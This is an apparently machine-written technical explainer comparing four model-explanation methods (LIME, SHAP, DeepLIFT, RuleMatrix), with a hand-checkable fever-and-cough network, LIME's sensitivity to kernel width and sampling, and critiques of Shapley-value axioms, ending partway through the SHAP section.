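# SHAP, DeepLIFT and RuleMatrix: what each does to explain a neural network, and how each differs from LIME

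## What the four tools explain, and for whom

LIME, SHAP, DeepLIFT and RuleMatrix are four methods for explaining what a trained machine-learning model does. They appeared between 2016 and 2018, as neural networks were spreading into fields such as medicine and finance, where people want to know the reasons for a decision. LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT each explain a single prediction by assigning each input a number for its contribution. RuleMatrix describes the model as a whole with a list of IF-THEN rules.

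### What a neural network classifier does

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes. It takes a list of numbers, the features of the case, and outputs a probability for each class; the class with the highest probability is the prediction. In *RuleMatrix*, Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018) worked with a small neural network that sorted women into those with diabetes and those without. Their data covered 768 women of Pima Indian heritage, with eight features for each, including plasma glucose, body mass index and the number of previous pregnancies.

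A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which does a short calculation. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, which sets how strongly that number counts, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. A popular choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) gives a cartoon example in which one neuron stands for "dog". The signal for paws in the picture is weak, at 0.17, and its weight is 18, so paws add about 3 to the total. Two other signals add very little and the bias is −5, so the total is below zero and the ReLU outputs 0, which means "no dog".

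The gradient is the list of rates at which the output changes when each input, or each weight, changes slightly. A logit is the raw score for a class before a final function converts the scores into probabilities; Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, give the standard formulas. With two classes, a logit of 5 becomes a probability of 0.993 and a logit of 10 becomes 0.99995, so a feature that doubles the logit from 5 to 10 hardly changes the probability. Anyone who explains "the output" therefore has to specify whether they mean the logit or the probability.

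### Why the weights do not give the reasons

A training procedure sets a neural network's weights. It starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly uses the gradient to adjust them until the network's answers on known cases are mostly right. People design the procedure, but they do not choose what the network learns. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe the inner workings of neural networks as something researchers do not understand.

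Even a small network's weights do not explain its decisions. The diabetes network had two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 20 neurons each. With a single output neuron, that makes 160 + 400 + 20 = 580 weights. A doctor could read them all on a sheet of paper and still not know the reasons for a diagnosis, because no weight has a fixed meaning across patients. If a neuron's total is negative for one patient, its ReLU outputs zero, and the weights leading out of that neuron have no effect on her result. For the next patient, the same neuron may be on.

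The problem is worse in large networks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes ordinary networks as having billions of weights, with each neuron connected to thousands of others and most neurons apparently doing several unrelated jobs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, proper names or code, depending on the context. A label such as "the dog neuron" is therefore usually inaccurate, as Donner and colleagues warn about their own cartoon.

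Ming and colleagues recall a health-care project by Caruana and colleagues in which a neural network clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much simpler model built on one weighted sum. The experts still used logistic regression because they thought it too risky to let a network they could not inspect make decisions about patients.

A model can also be accurate on test cases for the wrong reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) cites a medical data set in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. A model that relies on the ID number will do well on test cases from the same data set and badly in a clinic. An explanation that listed "patient ID" near the top would reveal this fault, which would be hard to spot from the raw predictions.

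### The vocabulary of explanations

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why the network put a particular woman in the diabetes class. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all the cases it is likely to be given. These correspond to two kinds of trust that Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish, trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. A good local explanation may be a poor global one, because a feature can matter a great deal for one patient and very little across the population, or the reverse.

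An attribution is a local explanation that gives each feature a signed number for how much it contributed to the prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this as distributing credit or blame. They distinguish attribution from interpretability, which they treat as a property of the model, meaning how far a person can predict or audit its behaviour from its structure alone. Computing an attribution for one patient answers one narrow question about her, but it does not make the diabetes network easier to read.

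A surrogate is a simple, readable model trained to imitate the model being explained. It can imitate the whole model or only the model's behaviour close to one case. Surrogates are convenient because the original model doesn't have to be simplified, but they explain it only as far as they imitate it accurately.

A method is model-agnostic if it only requires feeding inputs to the model and recording the outputs, without access to the model's internal workings. Such a method works on a neural network, a large collection of decision trees, or a model on another company's server.

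### The four tools

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. Its intended users include people with no training in machine learning, such as doctors. For example, a doctor might see that a model predicts flu, and that sneezing and headache support the prediction while the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can then decide whether to believe the prediction.

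SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory to divide a single prediction among the model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They write for users of complex models in general, and hope that explanations will help these users trust a model appropriately, improve it, and understand the process it models.

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) traces differences from a reference input back through the network. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. They name no particular audience, but they tested it on images of handwritten digits and on simulated DNA, where the task is to find the short sequences that regulatory proteins bind to. These tests suggest a researcher who has access to the network and wants to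 know what patterns it has learned.

RuleMatrix, from 2018, imitates the network with a list of rules, displayed as a matrix with a row for each rule and a column for each feature. Ming and colleagues noticed that most visual tools then served people who build models, so they designed theirs for experts in fields such as health care, finance and security who know little about machine learning but have to work with its results.

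The four tools differ in whether they explain one prediction or the whole model, whether they need access to the model's internals, and whether they give the user numbers or rules.

| Tool | One prediction or whole model | Outside view or inside access | Numbers or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | One prediction | Outside | Numbers |
| SHAP | One prediction | Outside; some faster versions need the inside | Numbers |
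| DeepLIFT | One prediction | Inside | Numbers |
| RuleMatrix | Whole model | Outside | Rules |

The table simplifies the tools slightly. Ribeiro and colleagues offer a procedure for picking a few representative predictions, whose explanations together give the reader some sense of the whole model. Their general definition would even allow a small decision tree or a list of rules as the local surrogate, though in practice they use weighted sums. A RuleMatrix user can also enter a single case and see which rule applies to it. That rule belongs to the surrogate, so although it looks like a local explanation, the network may have reached the same answer another way.

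DeepLIFT has inside access to the network, using its weights and the output of every neuron, but it still produces only a number for each input. These numbers don't explain what any neuron does. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that Barez and colleagues survey, studies what neurons do and how the network works internally.

### A patient with a fever and a cough

The tools are easier to compare on an example small enough to check by hand. Lundberg and Lee used one when they asked people to divide the credit for a model's output among its inputs. The model computes a "sickness score" from two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 0 for a person with neither symptom, 5 with either one alone, and 2 with both.

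This example is medically odd, since a second symptom lowers the score, but it is a useful test because fever's effect on the score depends on whether there is a cough. Real networks have many such dependencies, while this example has exactly one.

Let *a* be 1 if the patient has a fever and 0 if not, and let *b* be the same for a cough. A very small network computes the score:

f = 5(a + b) − 8 max(0, a + b − 1)

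The expression max(0, a + b − 1) is a ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 on each symptom and a bias of −1. It is zero unless both symptoms are present. The output adds 5 for each symptom and subtracts 8 times the neuron's value.

| Fever (a) | Cough (b) | 5(a + b) | ReLU neuron | Score f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |

The patient in the last row has both symptoms and a score of 2. To explain that score, we need to know how much the fever contributed to it.

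One way to measure the fever's contribution is to remove the fever. The patient then has only a cough, and the score rises from 2 to 5, so the fever's contribution is −3. The gradient gives the same figure. With both symptoms present, the ReLU neuron is on, and the score changes at a rate of 5 − 8 = −3 as *a* increases.

But a healthy person scores 0, and this patient scores 2. The two symptoms are the only difference between them, so one or both must have raised the score. Because fever and cough enter the formula in the same way, it would be strange to credit only the cough. On this reasoning, the fever's contribution is positive.

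Both arguments look sound, but they reach figures with opposite signs because they use different comparisons. The −3 comes from comparing the patient with the same patient without the fever, while the positive figure comes from a comparison with someone who has no symptoms. The disagreement isn't due to missing information, since the whole network is on the page and anyone can check every step.

Neither answer can replace the other. By the removal argument, the cough also contributes −3, and the two contributions add up to −6, which can't explain why the score is 2 above a healthy person's. A positive number for fever would mislead a reader who wanted to know whether the score would rise or fall without the fever.

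All of this comes from the one ReLU neuron. Without it, the score would be 5a + 5b, a fever would add 5 with or without a cough, and both comparisons would give the same answer. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, which is true of a weighted sum because you can read each feature's effect from its weight. Once features interact, someone has to choose a definition of "contribution" before computing it. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method rests on such a choice, and they want researchers to state theirs along with their results.

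Whichever comparison one prefers, the answer explains the network's score, not the patient's illness. To "remove the fever" means to change a 1 to a 0 in the network's input. Sarpong and Commey point out that an attribution bears on real-world effects, such as whether a patient would be better or worse off without the fever, only under assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state and which hold even more rarely.

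## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

LIME explains a prediction by comparing the case with many altered copies of itself. It makes the copies by switching features off at random and records the model's output for each one. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to those outputs, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. The feature weights in that sum are the explanation.

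### The algorithm step by step

LIME first rewrites the case as a simplified input, a string of ones and zeros that marks which parts are present. The original case has all its parts, so its string is all ones. The parts of a text are its distinct words, and the parts of an image are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The model may work on something much less readable, such as long lists of numbers that stand for words, but the explanation is given only in terms of the words.

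LIME needs an extra step for tables of numbers, because a value such as a glucose level can't be present or absent. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that the standard software divides each column into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the data. A one then means that a value is in the same range as the value in the case being explained. The user might learn, for example, that a glucose level in the top quarter raised the predicted probability of diabetes.

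LIME then makes altered copies of the input, 5,000 by default. For text, it randomly chooses how many words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks the words at random. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that removing a word deletes every occurrence of it. The average copy therefore lacks about half of the distinct words, which makes it very different from the original. For images, LIME fills the missing patches with grey, which is one of several ways to represent absence.

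The model then gives its output for each copy, usually the probability of the class in question. LIME needs nothing else from the model.

LIME weights each copy by its closeness to the original, using a function called the exponential kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the case, z is the copy, D is a distance between them, and σ is the kernel width. The weight is 1 for an exact copy, 0.37 at a distance of σ, and 0.02 at twice that distance. For text, the weight depends only on how many of the distinct words are missing. With the default width, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives a weight of 0.98 to a copy missing a tenth of those words, 0.50 to one missing half, and 0.02 to one missing nine tenths.

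The last step is to fit the surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

For each copy z, the loss L takes the squared difference between the model's output f(z) and the surrogate's output g(z′), where z′ is the copy's string of ones and zeros. It multiplies each squared difference by the copy's kernel weight and adds up the results. The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω(g) to zero if the sum uses at most K features and to infinity if it uses more, so an explanation can't use more than K features.

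Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME approximates them with the lasso, a form of regression whose penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. It then refits the weights of the selected features by weighted least squares, without the penalty.

Ribeiro and colleagues name two limits of this design. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain that label, because the tone is in every patch. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no weighted sum will fit it well. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

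### LIME on the sickness score

With two symptoms there are only four possible patients, so there is no need to sample, and a limit on the number of features makes no difference. The scores are 0 with no symptoms, 5 with either one alone and 2 with both. The surrogate has the form

g = intercept + w · (fever) + w · (cough)

with the same weight w for both symptoms, because they enter the network in the same way.

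Suppose first that all four patients count equally. The best fit has w = +1 and an intercept of 2. It gives a score of 2 for the healthy person, 3 for one symptom and 4 for both, and each score differs from the model's by 2. The patient being explained has both symptoms, so the surrogate's score is 4 and the model's is 2.

Now let the kernel count. The patient has weight 1. Each person with one symptom removed has weight q = exp(−1/σ²), and the healthy person has weight q². Least squares then gives

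w = (5q − 3) / (1 + q), with intercept 8 / (1 + q)²

| Kernel width σ | Weight per symptom | Intercept | Surrogate's score for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | +0.50 | 2.53 | 3.53 |
| About 1.4 | 0 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| 1 | −0.85 | 4.28 | 2.58 |
| 0.5 | −2.86 | 7.71 | 2.00 |
| Towards 0 | −3 | 8 | 2 |

A fever adds 5 to the score of a person without a cough and subtracts 3 from the score of a person with one. LIME's weight w is a weighted average of these two effects, and the kernel width sets the proportions. A wide kernel weights them equally, which gives +1, while a narrow kernel keeps only the −3, because this patient has a cough.

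LIME can therefore produce either the −3 or the positive number from the two arguments, depending on the kernel width. At a width of about 1.4, it gives the fever a weight of about zero, even though the fever changes the score in every possible comparison. Because the width affects what a LIME weight measures, a weight reported without it is incomplete. The default width that Garreau and von Luxburg describe for tables grows with the square root of the number of features. With two symptoms, this default gives the fever a positive weight, but it is close to the width at which the sign changes.

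The −3 is the limit for a plain least-squares fit. The standard software adds a small penalty on large weights, and when the kernel is so narrow that hardly any copy affects the fit, the penalty shrinks the weights to zero.

LIME also lacks local accuracy, the property that the attributions plus the starting value equal the model's output, because nothing in its objective enforces it. With equal weights, the surrogate starts at 2 for a healthy person and reaches 4 for the patient, while the model's scores are 0 and 2. With a very narrow kernel, it reaches the correct 2 for the patient but starts at 8 for the healthy person. SHAP achieves local accuracy by using a different kernel.

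### The original tests

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses and whether people can use its explanations. For the first test, they needed to know which features the models used, so they trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative using at most ten words for any one review. LIME, also limited to ten words, recovered more than 90% of the words the models used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

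A simpler method, which repeatedly removed the most influential word until the prediction changed, did much worse than LIME on the decision trees. Removing one word from a tree's input often changes nothing, because the tree may need two changes before it takes another branch. LIME avoids this problem by removing many words at once.

However, recall only measures whether the right words are on the list. In the sickness example, LIME would score 100% at nearly every kernel width, because both symptoms are on the list whether their weights are +1 or −3. The test is evidence that LIME can find which features matter to a simple model, but it doesn't measure whether the sign and size of the weights are right.

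The best-known demonstration used a classifier that separated internet newsgroup messages about atheism from those about Christianity. The classifier was right on 94.0% of the test messages, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such words by hand, trained a second classifier, and then tried both classifiers on web pages about the two subjects.

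| Classifier | Original test messages | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all words | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained after cleaning | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier had the higher score on the usual test. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, mostly picked the better one after comparing explanations of a few messages. They also did well with explanations from the simpler word-removal method, though not as well as with LIME, so part of their success came from seeing any reasonable list of influential words.

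In another experiment, different recruits improved the bad classifier by marking words it should ignore. Three rounds of marking took just under 11 minutes in total and produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Then they showed the students the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the background.

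| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a likely feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the students answered the same questions twice, and the study had no comparison group that answered them again without seeing explanations. The fault was also easy to show with patches, since snow fills whole areas of a picture. The study is good evidence that LIME can expose a glaring fault like this to people who know what such faults look like.

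### From single predictions to a view of the model

Ribeiro and colleagues use a procedure called submodular pick to choose a few representative predictions. It searches for a small set of cases whose explanations cover as many important features as possible.

SP-LIME first runs LIME on every case in a collection and records the absolute values of the weights in a grid, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. A feature's importance is the square root of its column total, so a feature that helps explain many cases ranks high. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations, with each feature counted once.

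The procedure then repeatedly picks the case that adds the most coverage, until it reaches the number of cases the user is willing to read. If the first case already shows the second and third features, another case with only those two adds nothing, so the procedure picks one with features the user has not seen. Coverage with such diminishing returns is called "submodular", which guarantees that picking cases this way achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

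In the newsgroup experiment, people chose the better classifier more often when submodular pick selected the messages than when they were selected at random. Submodular pick doesn't carry over directly to images, because a patch in one image doesn't correspond to a patch in another. Ribeiro and colleagues left that problem open.

A set of explanations can cover every important word and still be a poor guide to what the model will do with a new message. A local surrogate is itself a small model, so it can also make predictions for cases other than the one it was fitted to explain. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) describes a procedure that generates a few hundred local surrogates and measures how far each one's predictions are from the original model's on every case in the data. It then selects a handful, one at a time, so that at least one of them is accurate for as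 many cases as possible.

On many of the twelve data sets tested, five surrogates matched the model's predictions on new cases as closely as the full set of 500 did, and sometimes more closely. On census income data, ExplainReduce was at least as accurate as submodular pick, and both took only seconds.

The user gets five weighted sums instead of hundreds, and a new case takes the surrogate of the most similar known case. This rule is a weak point because somebody has to choose the distance that defines "similar". On the same income data, one weighted sum for the whole population matched the model more closely on new cases than even the full set of local surrogates did, although it was acceptably accurate for only about 60% of people.

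ExplainReduce relies on an observation by Seppäläinen and colleagues that many different local surrogates often fit the same case almost equally well. This redundancy helps anyone who wants a short summary, but it also means that the explanation LIME returns for a case may depend a good deal on chance and the settings.

### What the settings and chance can change

The sign change in the sickness score can also occur in larger examples. Mardaoui and Garreau varied the kernel width for one text and found that LIME's weight for the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the width.

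In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on a simple case, a model that is already a weighted sum. The model was f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, and the data had ten features. LIME correctly gave the eight irrelevant features weights near zero. But with a kernel width of 1, it gave x₁ a weight of about 11.4 and x₂ a weight of about −4.1, although the model depends equally strongly on both. When they changed the width to 0.53, x₂ dropped out of the explanation. They used 10,000 samples and repeated the runs, so chance in the sampling cannot explain these results.

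That analysis measured distance slightly differently from the standard software. Garreau and von Luxburg later showed that, with the standard distance, the weights for such a model depend on the number of ranges but not on the kernel width. For a case in the middle of evenly spread data, going from four ranges per feature to five brought every weight close to zero. This happens because LIME compares a feature's average value in the case's own range with its average over the other ranges. If the case sits in the middle range of five, the two averages coincide, so the weight is close to zero however much the model relies on the feature. For a model that was not a weighted sum, trained on wine data, the sign of a weight did change with the kernel width.

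They advise keeping the kernel wide, and consider the default for tables satisfactory. A wide kernel makes the weights steadier, but it also averages over people quite unlike the patient, as the sickness score shows. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) found a similar result for images in *What does LIME really see in images?* For smooth models, LIME's weight for a patch resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one, so it too includes the model's behaviour far from the image being explained.

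Another problem is that LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same case can return different features. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the kernel made the method "fairly robust" to this noise. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* by running LIME 100 times on the same case. They made artificial data with eight features and divided it into six regions, each with a different set of three features that decided the answer. They trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, on this data and used LIME to find the top three features.

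The features LIME selected varied from run to run. In several regions, it also tended to select features that separate the regions from one another over those that decide the answer within the region. This happened because the copies were spread over too wide an area, so more runs would not have fixed it. When Zhang and colleagues drew the copies in one region from a range ten times narrower, LIME found the three features that mattered there.

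LIME's explanations are sometimes stable. On a random forest that imitated COMPAS, a commercial system for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending, LIME repeatedly selected the same five features, including race and age. For one newsgroup message, the top words were the same every time and made sense, but for another they were uninformative.

In theory, enough copies remove the sampling noise, and the simple model's weights settle on fixed values. A narrow kernel makes the explanation more specific to the case but also noisier, and so requires more copies, because it gives almost all of them a negligible weight and leaves few to fit. In Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee for text, the number of copies required grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and rises steeply as the kernel narrows. This is a worst-case figure, and LIME often settles with fewer.

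### Replacing the weighted sum

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of LIME to fix its weaknesses. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, sort them by the step they change. One variant estimates how many copies are needed for a stable explanation, another chooses the kernel width automatically to balance stability against fit, and several generate more realistic copies. It is hard to say which variant is best because about half have no published code and many papers compare their version only with the original LIME.

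Most of these variants keep the weighted sum, but NDT-LIME, introduced in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026), replaces it with a decision tree. It fits an ordinary decision tree to the altered copies, turns the tree into an equivalent small neural network, and softens its yes-or-no splits into gradual ones. It then uses the gradient to adjust the splits until the tree matches the model more closely near the case.

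They tested it on a neural network with four hidden layers, using eight data sets, and measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one no better than a constant. The tree fitted better than the weighted sum on seven of the eight. On Californian house prices, R² was 0.30 for the weighted sum and 0.96 for the tree, so the standard LIME explanation there described a surrogate that missed most of what the network did. The exception was house prices from Ames, Iowa, where R² was 0.87 for the weighted sum and 0.71 for the tree.

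The tree's explanations were less stable between runs on all eight data sets. The drop in stability was tiny on most, but on images of handwritten digits the average similarity between repeated explanations fell from 0.98 to 0.82. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variation reflects the tree's greater flexibility and may help uncover a more faithful explanation. However, a user who runs the tool only once cannot tell which of the possible explanations they got.

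A decision tree that split the patients by cough and then by fever would give the right sickness score for all four. But it would contain two effects of fever, +5 without a cough and −3 with one. A user who wanted a single number for fever would still have to decide how to combine them.

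## SHAP: dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP starts from a neutral case and adds the features of the real case one at a time, recording how much each one changes the model's output. The change often depends on which features have already been added, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members, and it is now called the Shapley value.

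### The Shapley value

In game theory, a cooperative game consists of players and a value function v, which gives the earnings of every group of players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. To compute v(S), we have to choose what "absent" means. For the sickness score, we can compare the patient with a healthy person, so an absent symptom is set to 0. The values of v are then the four scores already given.

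With two symptoms there are two orders:

| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | +5 | −3 | 2 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | +5 | 2 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | 2 |

Each symptom gets +1. The total is 2 in every row because the steps always start at the healthy person's score and end at the patient's, so the method guarantees local accuracy. LIME with a very wide kernel also gave +1 per symptom, but without local accuracy.

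Ten features have 3,628,800 orders but only 1,024 subsets, and all that matters to a feature is which others come before it. Grouping the orders by that set gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, M is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both fractions are 1/2, so the fever gets ½ · 5 + ½ · (−3) = 1. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can come second.

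For a model that is a weighted sum of independent features, the order in which features are added makes no difference. Each feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, which is the answer most people would give without game theory.

### From a few properties to a single answer

Others had used Shapley values to explain models before 2017. What Lundberg and Lee added was an argument that nothing else will do, for a whole class of methods that includes LIME and DeepLIFT. It has these premises:

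1. **Additive form.** The explanation is a weighted sum over the simplified input, g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M, where each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if not.
2. **Local accuracy.** For the case being explained, g equals the model's output.
3. **Missingness.** A feature absent from the case gets an attribution of zero.
4. **Consistency.** Suppose a feature adds at least as much in a new model as in the old one, whatever other features are present. Then its attribution must not be lower in the new model.
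5. **A fixed value function.** Everyone has agreed on what the model outputs when features are absent.

Only Shapley values meet all the conditions. Missingness adds little, and Lundberg and Lee say that all the methods they discuss already satisfy it. Consistency is the main constraint. For example, if engineers retrain the sickness network so that a cough counts for more, but a fever adds exactly what it did before in every comparison, consistency implies that the fever's attribution must stay the same.

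As worded, though, these premises don't single out the Shapley value, because another rule, "always add the fever before the cough", also satisfies them. It gives the fever +5 and the cough −3, which add up to 2, and it gives an absent symptom nothing. Each attribution is also a single step, such as the fever's step from 0 to 5, so if that step is larger in a new model, the attribution is larger too.

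Symmetry excludes it. This is the requirement that two features which add the same amount in every situation get the same attribution. Lundberg and Lee build on a 1985 theorem by the game theorist H. Peyton Young, and they describe one of Young's conditions as redundant in their setting. The fever-first rule shows that symmetry, at least, has to be on the list. The repair is easy, because Shapley assumed symmetry from the start. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, give the original four axioms:

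- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Dummy player:** a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** if two games are added together, so are each player's shares.

Frye and colleagues propose dropping symmetry and averaging only over orders that put causes before their effects. If we knew that the fever had brought on the cough, only the fever-first order would count, and the answer would be +5 and −3. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) discuss this proposal in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They see it as a weakness that the explanation then depends heavily on how much the user already knows about causes.

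### What a sum leaves out

SHAP assigns fever a value of +1, but adding a fever changes the score by either +5 or −3. A network that computed f = a + b would also give this patient a score of 2, and SHAP would explain it with the same two numbers, so somebody who saw only the explanation could not tell the two networks apart.

The weighted sum matches the network's output for two inputs, the healthy person and the patient. For someone with just a fever, the sum is 1 but the network outputs 5.

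Lundberg and Lee don't claim accuracy in between, and they list estimating interaction effects as a next step. On zeros and ones, the sickness network equals f = 5a + 5b − 8ab, so an explanation that listed 5, 5 and the interaction term's −8 would lose nothing. But explanations that include interactions can get long, because twenty features have 190 pairs, not counting triples.

The additive form also treats the list of features as given. Suppose the data record the cough in two columns that always agree, and the value function treats knowing one column as knowing both. There are now three players. The fever comes first in a third of the orders and adds 5. In the other two thirds, at least one cough column comes before the fever, so the fever adds −3. Its Shapley value is 5/3 − 2 = −1/3, and each cough column gets 7/6. The fever's attribution changes from positive to negative, even though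 the patient and the network's behaviour are unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues derive the general version of this effect. They worry that in fairness audits, one auditor might include a harmless-looking column that duplicates a sensitive one, while another might leave it out. A value function that ignores the link between the columns avoids the problem when the network uses only one of them, but ignoring such links has other drawbacks.

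### Do the axioms suit explanations?

Shapley's axioms concern the division of money, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that they carry over to dividing a prediction among features. They mainly object to additivity, the part of the linearity axiom about adding two games together. They quote a game theory textbook in which Osborne and Rubinstein call additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without additivity, other rules become possible, such as giving nothing to features that never matter and splitting the total equally among the rest.

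That rule is useless for a model such as 10a + 2b, because it gives each feature 6 when both are present. Kumar and colleagues agree that additivity is needed here, but argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for models that aren't sums. One example is a model that multiplies its inputs, which are independent and average zero. The expected product is zero until the last feature is added, so that feature gets all the credit. Each feature is last equally often, so they get equal shares whatever their values. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5.

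Whether equal shares are appropriate depends on the question. Replacing either input by its average of zero makes the product zero, so in that sense the inputs are equally necessary. But raising the 0.1 by 0.1 doubles the output, while raising the 10 by 0.1 increases it by 1%. A user can't tell from the equal shares which small change would affect the output most.

Lundberg and Lee partly answer the objection to additivity by assuming consistency instead. The equal-split rule violates consistency. If the model changes from 10a + 2b to 10a + 4b, the rule raises a's share from 6 to 7, although a contributes the same amount as before. Anyone who rejects additivity while keeping symmetry and local accuracy also has to reject consistency, which is harder to dismiss as a mathematical convenience.

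Kumar and colleagues give another example, about people who want to change a model's decision. A model scores people by f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, against an average of 0, so the single feature gets an attribution of +2. Her score is already at its maximum, and any change to x would lower it, yet she could read the positive attribution as a reason to raise x. The +1 for fever could be misread in the same way.

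Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things to one another. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they pick out a few causes instead of dividing the credit among all of them. Suppose beetles grow long wings only if they live at a certain temperature and carry at least one of two mutations. To explain the long wings of a beetle with both mutations, people tend to name the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. If we score long wings as 1 and normal wings as 0, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. This ranking agrees with human preference, but the mutations' shares are harder to interpret, since removing either one alone would have changed nothing.

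A common form of SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction. If the four possible patients in the sickness example were equally common, the average score would be 3, which none of them has. To avoid this, a user can choose a specific comparison, such as the healthy person.

A more modest defence of SHAP doesn't claim that there is one correct attribution. Sarpong and Commey think there is usually no answer to which of two methods is correct, because choosing a method amounts to choosing which axioms to keep. On that view, the uniqueness theorem specifies exactly which axioms users accept when they use Shapley values, but it can't establish whether they should accept them.

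### A score of zero for the feature that decides

A harsher line of criticism began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which proves that exact Shapley values can give zero to a feature that matters and a non-zero score to one that doesn't. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a case small enough to check by hand:

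| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. Because x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ alone determines the output. The value function is the average output over all rows that match the known features. When neither feature is known, the average is 0.75. If x₁ comes first, it raises the value to 1, a gain of 0.25, and x₂ then adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, it raises the value to 1.25, a gain of 0.5, and x₁ then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. Averaged over the two orders, x₁ gets 0 because its gain and loss cancel, and x₂ gets 0.25 even though it has no effect on the output here.

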